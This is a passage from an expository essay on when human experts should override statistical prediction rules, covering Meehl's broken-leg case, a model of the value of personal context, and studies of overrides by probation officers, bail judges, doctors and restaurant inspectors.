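If the clinic wants as many correct predictions as possible, it should predict success whenever a patient's chance is above 50%. A good reason to think that Jones's chance is 60% instead of 75% is therefore informative, but it doesn't justify predicting failure. If therapy is cheap and the clinic would offer it to anyone with at least a 20% chance, only a fact that lowers a patient's chance below 20% should change the decision. Such exceptions are rarer still, and can make up at most 31% of these patients.

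Suppose the staff reject 60 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.75. At most 25 of the 100 would have failed, so the staff are wrong about at least 35 of the 60, however perceptive they are. The closer the formula's prediction is to certainty, the fewer exceptions the staff can correctly make. Glotz stays at home on only one Friday in ten, so broken legs, colds, dinner invitations, unmarked essays and all other reasons for an exception can together account for no more than a tenth of his Fridays.

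The argument depends on the formula still being calibrated for the patients in question. If the clinic's population has changed and only 55% of patients with this score now respond, up to 90% of them could belong to groups with a success rate of 50% or less. If staff repeatedly disagree with the formula and turn out to be right, it is probably out of date. The remedy is to re-estimate it from recent patients, because overriding it for individual patients would not correct the formula.

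### Patterns too rare to count

A clinician may accept all this and reply that Jones is one of the few, usually because several facts, none remarkable alone, together form a pattern the clinician recognises. The obvious test is to search the files for earlier patients with the same pattern and count how many failed.

Often no past patient matches the clinician's full pattern. If the pattern has six features, each found independently in a quarter of patients, about one patient in 4,000 will have all six. A clinic with 2,000 files would therefore have an average of 0.5 matches. Dropping three of the features would produce about 30 matches, but the clinician can fairly object that these patients lack the pattern that matters. The files therefore can't show whether the clinician is right.

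Research on more common combinations of facts suggests that combinations generally matter less than clinicians tend to believe. Grove and Meehl compared formulas in which one fact can strengthen the effect of another with formulas that just add the facts up. The more elaborate formulas did better on average, but almost entirely because of Goldberg's very large 1965 study of a personality test. Without that study, their advantage was about two percentage points. This finding does not rule out a rare pattern that matters a great deal, because a formula can only include combinations that occur often enough for someone to estimate their effects.

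Meehl thought the clinician's argument could still have merit without a frequency. He appealed to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between two meanings of probability. One is how often something happens in a class of cases, and the other is how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. A jury may find that the evidence strongly supports a guilty verdict without any table of similar trials, and a clinician's evidence about Jones might support a prediction of failure in the same way.

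Nobody knows how to calculate this degree of support from the facts in a case conference. The clinic has a figure of 0.75 based on counting and an opposing argument that seems strong to the person who made it. The only available measure of the argument's strength is the clinician's confidence, and the psychologist who diagnosed a problem with mother-figures may have felt very confident too.

### Keeping a record of confidence

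Meehl proposed testing whether experts' confidence predicts when they are right. Each time experts disagree with the formula, they write down how confident they are, and someone later records who was right. The clinic then allows overrides only at confidence levels where experts have been right often enough. The last paragraph of Meehl's 1954 book, which Recht quotes, already contains the idea. There, Meehl argues that if a clinician protests, "This time I'm surer," we should find out how often such guesses have succeeded when the clinician felt that way, and ignore the protest if they have succeeded less often than the table.

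Even if each pattern a clinician notices is unique, the clinic can group the cases in which the clinician felt certain and count how often the clinician was right. Suppose the staff predicted failure for 200 patients whom the formula expected to respond, and the clinic treated all of them anyway. The staff were fairly sure about 120 of these patients, and 84 responded. They were sure about 60, and 36 responded. They were certain about 20, and only five responded. The clinic should follow the staff when they are certain and the formula otherwise. If patients in the last group really had a 50% chance of responding, 15 or more failures among 20 would occur only about 2% of the time.

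The clinic in this example has to treat patients even when its staff expect the treatment to fail, because if it turned them away, it would never learn whether the staff were right. A clinic that wants such a record must therefore follow the formula for a while and only note the staff's objections. This may be hard to accept when the staff feel certain that a treatment will do harm.

Otherwise the work is cheap. Grove and Meehl say that a clerk or first-year trainee could tally the successes and failures, and that a clinic could record its case conferences to collect clinicians' reasons for and against a decision. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Each clinician also needs a separate record, since only a few experts beat a formula.

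Recht objects to giving the actuary the final word in this way, because a person affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average. That is true, but it is hard to see what besides average results could justify an override. As Höltgen argues, we can't judge a forecast of 0.6 or 0.75 from a single outcome, because either outcome is compatible with it. We can judge a policy, such as overriding the formula whenever a particular clinician feels certain. A single outcome can, however, discredit a prediction very close to 0 or 1. If Glotz turns up at the cinema on crutches, the near-zero forecast that he would go was badly wrong. Broken-leg cases therefore need a track record less than other exceptions do, which is another reason to trust them more.

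Höltgen also rejects the idea that probability is an objective relation between evidence and a conclusion. On Höltgen's account, every probability is the output of a method that turns a few features of a situation into a number, and a human forecaster is roughly such a method, though one that is hard to write down. A set of probabilities is useful if it is calibrated. This account supports Meehl's remedy without relying on Carnap, because it gives the clinic the same reason to check a clinician's hunches as to check a formula.

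A good record is evidence about future cases only if it is long enough and those cases resemble the recorded ones. Höltgen shows that if a forecaster's predictions are too high or too low by 0.2 on average over a large set, at most about a tenth of samples of 200 drawn from that set will show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 will. A clinic that sees 20 certain objections a year would need ten years to collect 200. Large differences show up much sooner, as in the example with 20 patients, but the clinic could not use its record to make fine distinctions between levels of confidence. A person who faces a grave decision only once or twice will never have a long enough record of their own choices, and Höltgen suggests that more caution about risk may then be sensible.

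People can sometimes learn how far to trust extra information when the results come quickly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 1998 experiment in which business students forecast a series of numbers using rumours about where it would go next. The students used the correct rumours successfully and soon identified the false ones. After a run of false rumours, they briefly gave too little weight to correct ones. But in other laboratory studies in the same review, people used extra information less well than they could have and gave it no more weight as they gained practice. Therapists get far less feedback than the students did, so their unaided sense of when to trust themselves is likely to be worse. Researchers have since studied how officials' overrides turn out and devised formal tests of whether a disagreement adds information.

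### When knowing the person's circumstances helps

The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande generalized from the broken leg that no formula can allow for "the infinite range of such exceptional events". Someone who can talk to the person would then seem to have a great advantage over a formula. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, quote Gawande and use a mathematical model to examine whether this is true.

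In the model, n yes-or-no facts describe a person. The evaluator wants to know something that depends on those facts, such as how serious an illness is. Every evaluator has the standard facts, such as symptoms and laboratory results. Others are nonstandard, such as religious practices, finances or data from a fitness tracker. An algorithm receives a large share of the nonstandard facts, the same ones for every patient. A doctor learns a smaller share, but the facts can differ between patients, perhaps one patient's sleeping habits and another's money troubles. Which facts the doctor learns can matter a great deal, because dizziness, for example, means something different in a patient who is fasting. Each evaluator then gives the average value for everyone who shares the facts that evaluator knows.

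Iakovlev and Liang assume that the conversation brings out the facts that would help the patient most, up to the number the doctor can take in. They don't model how the conversation does this. The *value of context* is how much better off the patient is with a doctor who has these facts than with an evaluator who has only the standard ones. They also assume that the doctor draws exactly the right conclusion from the facts, so the model leaves out the inconsistency that makes real experts less accurate.

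Context can greatly improve an estimate. Suppose a patient's score is +1 if two facts match and −1 if they do not, but only one of the facts is routinely collected. Without the other, a match is as likely as not, so the best estimate is 0. Learning the other fact makes the estimate exactly right. But if the score depends only on the routinely collected fact, nothing else the patient says can improve the estimate.

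Patients seldom know which of these situations they are in, so Iakovlev and Liang ask how much context is worth on average, under two assumptions about the patient's beliefs. The first is that the patient has no idea how the nonstandard facts matter, so swapping the labels of two such facts, or swapping "yes" and "no" for one of them, would not change the patient's expectations. The second is that people do not become more predictable as the number of facts grows. Extra facts allow a more complicated relationship between the facts and the outcome, but the initial uncertainty about the outcome stays the same. To support this assumption, Iakovlev and Liang point out that credit and healthcare algorithms use millions of inputs and still make many errors.

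Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. Suppose there are ten facts, all nonstandard, and a separate coin toss sets the score of each of the 1,024 possible combinations at +1 or −1. A doctor who learns one fact still has 512 combinations left, and the average of 512 coin tosses is usually within about 0.04 of zero. Revealing the best of the ten facts raises the estimate by less than 0.1 on average.

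Now suppose there are 20 facts and the doctor can learn two. There are 190 pairs to choose from, but even the best choice raises the estimate by less than 0.01 on average, because each pair leaves 262,144 combinations of the other facts, whose average is very close to zero. As the number of facts grows, the number of possible choices grows too, but the number of combinations left to average over grows so much faster that the choice hardly matters.

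The algorithm can have the advantage even when the number of facts is modest. In one of the paper's examples, the doctor learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm receives 90%. Under a mild condition on how the patient's welfare depends on the evaluation, a patient who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm whenever there are at least 14 facts. With exactly 14, the doctor learns one ideally chosen fact and the algorithm receives 12 arbitrary ones. Someone who dislikes risk, and whose pay will equal the evaluation, should choose the human instead, because the human learns so little that the evaluation stays close to the average, which makes the pay safer.

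These results depend heavily on the assumption of ignorance, which can allow for cases as strange as the coin-toss example. In that example, an algorithm that received 18 of the 20 facts would reduce the average squared error by only a quarter, because the last two facts could still reverse the prediction. But for prisoners and students, a few familiar facts, such as earlier convictions or school grades, predict moderately well by themselves, and adding others seldom turns a favorable prediction into an unfavorable one. Iakovlev and Liang would count such familiar facts as standard, so their assumption is reasonable mainly for facts that nobody has studied.

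They also show that the result fails when only a few facts matter and a conversation can cover all of them. If a job candidate's ability depends on ten nonstandard facts and an interview has time for ten, the interviewer can learn everything relevant. Whether the result holds depends on how many facts are relevant and how many a person can communicate, so research can change the answer. An algorithm may diagnose a disease from features of a scan that no one can put into words, but if researchers later identify and name a few of those features, a doctor can ask about them.

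The result can also fail when people know whether each fact is a good or bad sign. In one example, every "yes" is a good sign, and an evaluator who has no facts gives everyone a score of 0.25. A person whose answers are all "yes" can raise their score to 0.275 by revealing a tenth of them. This gain is small, but it stays the same however many facts there are. Dawes's work on rough weights suggests that such knowledge is common, since experts usually know which facts are good signs even when they misjudge how much each one matters.

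The exception closest to Meehl's broken-leg case is a fact with a known effect. For example, a patient with a possible thyroid condition may have lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and know that this raises the risk. The doctor's standard questions may not cover it, but the patient can mention it, and the diagnosis may change considerably. Once the patient has revealed all such facts, the theorem applies to the remaining details, and the patient can expect to gain little by going through them.

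A broken leg is a fact of this kind, so the theorem does not conflict with Meehl's example. But it does undermine the inference from one broken leg to an infinite range of exceptions. Countless unusual things are true of every person, and they give no reason to expect the formula to be wrong about that person until someone knows what they mean. Iakovlev and Liang suggest treating the standard facts as an algorithm's inputs and the nonstandard facts as extra information that a human supervisor might bring up. On that reading, a supervisor who notices that a case is unusual, but can't say whether the unusual feature should raise or lower the prediction, should usually leave the prediction alone. Meehl reached much the same view by asking for an effect that is nearly certain and doesn't depend on a doubtful theory.

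Iakovlev and Liang acknowledge that language models do not fit neatly on either side of the comparison, because people can explain their circumstances to them. Like the doctor, an AI that learns about a user only through conversation has a few facts particular to that user. Iakovlev and Liang conclude that someone who wants accuracy should prefer an algorithm trained on many facts to a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals fewer. That advice is sound when the user doesn't know which facts matter, but the user with the job offer and the sick father knows that the illness does. So an AI adviser will usually learn more by asking whether the user knows of anything that would change the answer than by collecting more details about the user's life.

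## What happens when officials override statistical rules

### Probation officers and the federal risk score

Many officials use a statistical rule that they are free to override, and their records can be used to test how well people recognise exceptions. One of the largest studies, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision, either on probation or after prison. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues checked which of them were arrested for a new crime within two years of their first assessment.

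The rule is the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. A probation officer scores each person on 15 items, which cover criminal history, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social ties and attitudes. Totals range from 0 to 18, where 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 is low/moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate, and 13 or more is high. People at higher levels get closer supervision. An officer who thinks someone's score is too high or too low can choose a different level, if a supervisor approves.

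Officers overrode the score for 27,480 people, or 10.6% of the total. About half of these overrides followed a written policy for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. The rest were discretionary, and the officer had to justify each one. About 99% of all overrides raised the person's level. When officers overrode a low rating, they moved the person straight to high in 47% of cases.

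The table shows how well the levels predicted arrest before and after the officers changed them.

| Reason for the override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of changed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These figures cover only the people whose level changed, so the loss of accuracy across the whole caseload was smaller. Most of the loss came from the policy on sex offences, which put 93% of the people it affected in the top level and so did almost nothing to distinguish between them. The discretionary overrides, which are closer to the clinical judgments Meehl had in mind, also made predictions worse, but by less.

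Cohen and colleagues also matched 25,180 overridden people with people in the same court district who had no override and were similar in score, age, race and sex. For these pairs, they report the odds of arrest instead of the AUC. At the same final level, overridden people had about 60% lower odds of arrest than the people matched with them. This is unsurprising because a typical override puts a person with a low score among people with high scores.

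Comparing people who started at the same risk level is more informative. Among people whose rating officers overrode, police arrested 7% of those originally rated low, 19% of those rated low/moderate and 28% of those rated moderate. Cohen and colleagues' statistical model of the matched pairs implies rates of roughly 6%, 18% and 29% for people without an override. So the people whose ratings officers overrode were about as likely to be arrested as others with the same original rating. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments found the same.

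Closer supervision might have prevented some crimes that the officers had correctly foreseen. Cohen and colleagues doubt this because the arrest rate for overridden people was 15% under both the old and new levels, but the two rates had to match because they count the same people and the same arrests. Closer supervision can also uncover more offences, which would make the overrides look better than they were. The study also counts every arrest equally, so it can't show whether officers were good at spotting the few people who would do something terrible.

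The officers' written reasons are harder to defend. Drug and alcohol problems came up in 25% of discretionary overrides, mental health in 14%, and failure to comply with conditions and a violent history in 12% each. More than half of the reasons repeated something the score already included. An officer who raises someone's level because of drug use is usually counting it twice. Other reasons, such as electronic location monitoring, meant more work for the officer without implying more risk. Very few of these overrides can have been broken-leg cases.

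Canadian studies had similar results. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) examined a widely used risk scale on about 26,000 people. Officers overrode it for 35% of those convicted of sex offences and 15% of the others. For those convicted of sex offences, the scale alone had an AUC of 0.77 for any new offence and 0.74 for both violent and sexual offences, and overrides made its predictions less accurate. In an Ontario study, *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, 94% of overrides raised the risk level, and the changed levels were generally less accurate than the original ones.

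Too much caution does not fully explain why overrides reduce accuracy. Guay and Parent (2018), as summarised by Cohen and colleagues, studied 3,646 people in Canada, 237 of whom had their risk level overridden. Officers lowered the level in 144 of these cases, and the AUC for the overridden group still fell. Among 11,008 young people in Ohio, however, McCafferty (2015) found a decline too small to distinguish from chance.

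*Betting Against the Odds* looked for patterns in overrides among 15,744 people in Quebec. Overrides were rare and occurred under a few specific combinations of characteristics, which suggests that officers were mostly reacting to types of people. If a type is common enough to show up in such an analysis, researchers can usually test whether it belongs in the formula.

### How to score a judge when some outcomes are missing

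Every person in the federal study was living in the community, so the researchers could see who was arrested. Bail decisions, in which a judge releases or detains a defendant before trial, are harder to check because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new crime outside jail. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release and detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether the judge was right.

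Angelova, Dobbie and Yang avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm gives points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommends detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest scores for new crime. The judges may override it for any reason, but by law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ends.

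Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would also have released 80, but ten of them are people the judge detained. To compare the two, we need to know how those ten would have behaved. We might assume they would have behaved like released people with the same scores, but the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score leaves out. The result depends heavily on the assumption. 98% of the city's judges did worse than the algorithm if every detained defendant would have behaved well, but none of them did worse if every detained defendant would have offended.

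The way the court assigned cases makes it possible to infer how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Judges worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got at a given time was close to random, and the judges had similar caseloads. Some judges were much more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, the behaviour of those defendants shows how low-scoring people in general behave when released, including those whom stricter judges detain.

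When no judge releases everyone, Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge releases, and extend the line to 100%. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm recommended releasing. The line extends only a short way beyond the data because the most lenient judges released more than 95% of defendants, which reduces the usual risk of extrapolation.

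They also had to separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases 90% of defendants will probably see a higher misconduct rate than an algorithm that releases 80%, even if both rank the defendants in the same order, because the additional people are riskier. The researchers therefore compared the defendants this judge released with the 90% the algorithm scored as lowest risk. If the judge overrides the algorithm only to be more lenient, the two groups are identical and have the same misconduct rate. Because the groups are the same size, any difference in misconduct comes from whom the judge released.

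This comparison would make less sense for sentencing, where a judge may imprison a low-risk offender as punishment. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that a sentence therefore cannot be read as a forecast. Bail in this city had only one legal aim, so if misconduct was higher at the same release rate, the court had failed by its own standard.

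### What the bail judges achieved

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. At equal release rates, their decisions led to an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, more misconduct than the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues later published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, where they again report that 90% of judges do worse. They also report that 10% do better and that most judges' overrides are no better than random ones.

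The 2023 version estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half or above 90%. The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is much more precise, with a standard error of six points.

Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with the 14.7% expected if the city had released everyone. On these figures, the judges detained people who were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. But the difference is only about as large as the standard error of the 14.7% estimate. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

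Judges may have cared most about violent crime and tolerated missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. With offences weighted this way, 91% of judges did worse than the city's algorithm, which was a simple points system. When the comparison was with a machine-learning model, 95% did worse.

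Judges compared more favourably with a risk tool in another court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of such a tool in court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none. The tool's own recommendations contained more mistakes than the decisions of unaided judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. Overriding a poor rule does less harm than overriding a good one, and may do good. The mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, had tested its algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times.

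### How the better judges differed

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups, calling judges high-skill if the estimated probability that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who did worse. Even so, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. Luck does not explain the difference, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

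The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at the same levels of risk and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, though this estimate is imprecise.

To find out where the difference came from, the researchers trained a separate model for each group to copy its decisions from the facts the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically, so the groups must have used those facts in much the same way. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. In the older studies Dawes collected, such models usually beat the judges they copied, but here the high-skill judges' departures from their model reflected useful information.

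That information probably came from a written report. The judges in this city usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. It included information that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and warnings from court staff about a threat to a victim. The low-skill judges were more reluctant than the others to release people who had an address in another state or no telephone, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or had a warning in their report, although both facts did predict misconduct.

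These examples explain only a small part of the gap. When the researchers added the private information in the reports to their copies of the judges, the high-skill copy improved only slightly. Some of the high-skill judges' success may have come from preventing misconduct through supervision or treatment, rather than from predicting it better. They were 13 points more likely than the others to order supervision before trial and nine points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol, whereas the low-skill judges relied more on cash bail.

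The groups also reacted differently to vivid events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on release. A different judge usually released that person, and the case is almost irrelevant to the next defendant. Yet judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The low-skill judges accounted for this drop, while the high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. The drop was 10 points for defendants who were not white and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease.

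In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges said they gave less weight to demographic factors such as race, and more to mental health, addiction and defendants' finances. Finances matter because a judge who sets bail without knowing what a defendant can pay may detain that person by accident.

### Overrides made for other reasons

Officials may also override or follow a rule for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which is based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reports that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify harsh decisions while facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny.

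Blame seems to strongly affect whether officials follow a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges getting less of the blame when a release the algorithm recommended goes wrong. But elections can make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

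The same motive could explain why federal probation officers who override the score almost always raise the risk level. An officer who leaves a person at low risk may have to answer for a later violent crime, but few people will complain that the officer supervised someone too closely. If so, some officers raised the level as a precaution and may not have believed the person was more dangerous than the score indicated. A poor record of overrides is weaker evidence about people's ability to spot exceptions than it first appears, because many officials had other aims.

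### Hiring, medicine and restaurant inspections

In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. Angelova and colleagues cite this result alongside three medical studies with more mixed results. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the departures, and that many doctors chose no better than at random.

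Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. One possible reason is that they know more about medicine and the patient. Of all the people in these studies, a doctor deciding on their own treatment most resembles a user who disagrees with an AI about their own life, because both know the case first-hand. But the finding does not establish that departing from the guidelines makes them healthier. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that an algorithm's predictions did not help radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

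A trial in a US city's inspections department provides a cleaner test, because the restaurant inspectors were choosing among places they knew. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) report it in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, and an earlier draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues describes it in detail. In early 2016, each inspector ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The department then mixed these with restaurants that two algorithms had picked and gave the inspector the whole list in random order. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other used a machine-learning model with data from the review site Yelp.

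The department scored violations by seriousness, from one point for a building defect to five for a risk such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those picked by either algorithm alone averaged about five points more, and the simple average did almost as well as the elaborate model. But much of the gain was lost because inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves.

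Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because the department told the inspectors that it had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but did not say explicitly that an algorithm had picked them. Glaeser and colleagues also checked whether the inspectors were saving travel time, catching up on overdue visits, or focusing on more serious violations or more popular restaurants, and found little sign of improvement on any of these. This study also has missing outcomes, since inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. The researchers estimated how far the inspectors' choices of where to go could have distorted the comparison, and concluded that these choices could not account for the full gain.

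### Whether to allow overrides at all

Some researchers would ban overrides. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism*, advises people who assess sex offenders for the courts not to override a risk scale "under any circumstances". Helmus accepts that every scale omits relevant facts, but argues that experts have repeatedly made predictions worse when they tried to add those facts, and that their working conditions make this likely to continue. Expert intuition does well where events are regular and feedback is quick, as in weather forecasting, but people who assess offenders seldom have either advantage.

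Even Helmus allows professional judgment when no suitable rule exists. For example, researchers had not validated any actuarial scale for women who commit sex offences, so assessors had to rely on their judgment. Helmus also recommends using more than one scale for the most serious decisions. If two scales disagree, the assessor has a reason for caution that does not depend on a hunch.

The high-skill bail judges are the best argument against banning all overrides, because they show that people can improve on a good algorithm. If the high-skill group lowers misconduct by 1.5 points, the others raise it by 3.5, and the average is a rise of 2.4, then the high-skill group must handle about 22% of cases. Banning all overrides would lower the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, and banning them for everyone except the high-skill group would lower it by about 2.7. A complete ban would therefore achieve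 most of the possible improvement, and letting the skilled judges keep their overrides would lower the rate by roughly another 0.3 points.

The city would also have to know which judges to trust. The judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues found most of the individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how well a particular judge was doing. A probation office or a small clinic would find this even harder. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the facts that skilled judges use to the algorithm, so that every defendant benefits from them, and giving judges regular feedback about the people they released.

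Cohen and colleagues defend overrides on practical grounds, despite their own results. If officers could not change a level openly, they might enter false answers to get the score they wanted, or supervise a low-risk person as closely as a high-risk one. An open override at least leaves a record that someone can check. Cohen and colleagues want to keep overrides but make them rare. They cite advice from the developers of risk tools to override fewer than 10% of cases, or even only 2–3%.

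Limiting the number of overrides does not ensure that the remaining ones are good. Requiring the official to name a fact that the rule does not use would be better, and it would have excluded more than half of the reasons federal officers gave. But it would not have stopped a bail judge from detaining someone over an out-of-state address, so someone would also have to check which omitted facts predict misconduct.

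## How to test whether a disagreement carries new information

An expert whose overrides do more harm than good may still know something the rule leaves out. To find out, we can take people with the same score and check whether those whose score the expert disputed turn out differently from the rest.

Suppose a rule gives each of 200 patients a 0.75 chance of success, and an expert marks 40 of them as exceptions who will probably fail. The clinic treats all 200 anyway, and 150 succeed, so the rule is calibrated for this group. Of the 40 marked patients, 16 succeed (40%), compared with 134 of the other 160 (84%). If the expert had picked 40 patients at random, about 30 of them would have succeeded, and a number as low as 16 would almost never occur, so the marks carry new information. They also justify reversing the prediction, because most of the marked patients fail. Predicting success for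 everyone is right 150 times, while predicting failure for the marked patients and success for the rest is right 24 + 134 = 158 times.

Now suppose that 28 of the 40 marked patients succeed, and 122 of the other 160. The success rates are 70% and 76%, so the marks may carry a little information, but 40 patients picked at random would include 28 or fewer successes about 27% of the time. Reversing the prediction for the marked patients would reduce the number of correct predictions from 28 + 122 = 150 to 12 + 122 = 134.

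A disagreement carries new information if, among people with the same score, those the expert marks have a different success rate from those the expert doesn't mark. It justifies a reversal only if the rate among the marked people is low enough to change the decision. When the goal is to make as many correct predictions as possible, as in this example, that means below 50%. A disagreement can therefore carry new information without justifying a reversal. If 24 of the 40 had succeeded, and 126 of the others, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, but 60% of the marked patients would still have succeeded, so the clinic should go on predicting success.

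### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

A young patient with a long illness can get the same score as an old patient with a short one. An expert who correctly predicts which of them will do worse may be using a recorded fact that the rule weights badly, in which case a better rule would make the expert's opinion unnecessary. Comparing only patients with identical records would rule this out, but there are seldom enough of them. In an emergency-room study described below, grouping 2,893 patients by nine recorded facts produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

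Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a test between these extremes. They first choose a class of algorithms, such as every model a hospital could realistically use. They then look for groups of cases within which none of those algorithms predicts the outcome to any useful extent. If X is the recorded facts and Y the outcome, a group S qualifies when

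|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every algorithm f in the class, where α is a small tolerance. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is zero if, within the group, the algorithm's predictions are on average no higher for people who have the outcome than for people who don't.

The next step is to check whether the expert's opinion still predicts the outcome within each group. Alur and colleagues use past cases in each group to fit a line that predicts the outcome from the opinion. Where the expert's past opinions were uninformative, the line is flat, so a new opinion does not change the prediction.

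The covariance also determines how much the opinion improves the prediction. In the first version of the 200-patient example, let the expert's opinion be 0 for marked patients and 1 for the others. Its covariance with success is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8375 − 0.40), or 0.07. Using the marks reduces the average Brier penalty by the square of the covariance divided by the variance of the opinion, which is 0.07²/0.16, or about 0.031. The penalty falls from 0.1875 to 0.157. In the second version the covariance is 0.01, so the penalty falls by only 0.0006.

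Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance, minus an allowance of 2α. The factor of four comes from the fact that the variance of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed a quarter. The bound holds against every algorithm in the chosen class, however complex. But an algorithm outside the class might find the expert's signal in the recorded facts, so a positive result doesn't prove that the expert has private information.

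### Two medical tests

Alur and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays read for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. They compared eight leading algorithms from a public competition with three radiologists on 500 X-rays, using the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

In 148 of the 500 cases, all eight algorithms detected a collapsed lung. The algorithms could not distinguish between these patients, but the radiologists could to some extent. The published rates imply the following counts.

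| Who judged the 148 X-rays | Ill patients identified (of 106) | Healthy patients identified (of 42) | "Healthy" verdicts that were right | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | none given | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 18 of 35 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 20 of 49 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 8 of 15 | 107 |

Only 28% of these patients were healthy, so a radiologist's "healthy" verdict that is right 41% to 53% of the time is informative. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group, but they measured performance by a correlation, which is zero for anyone who gives all patients the same diagnosis. Two radiologists each diagnosed only one more patient correctly than the algorithms did, and the third diagnosed nine fewer correctly. Missing a collapsed lung is probably worse than a false alarm,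 so a "healthy" verdict is a good reason to look at the patient again, but not to reverse the diagnosis.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information about the patients. Alur and colleagues therefore regard the result as a lower limit on what a doctor who has met the patient could add. But the answers counted as correct also came from radiologists looking at the same images, so some of the apparent signal may be habits that radiologists share.

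*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* used real outcomes for 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors admitted 86% of them, though only about 42% of all the patients went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return after an early discharge. The doctors caught 99% of these serious cases, but only 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone who had more than 2 points on a standard score based on nine facts would have caught 97% of serious cases and been correct for 66% of patients.

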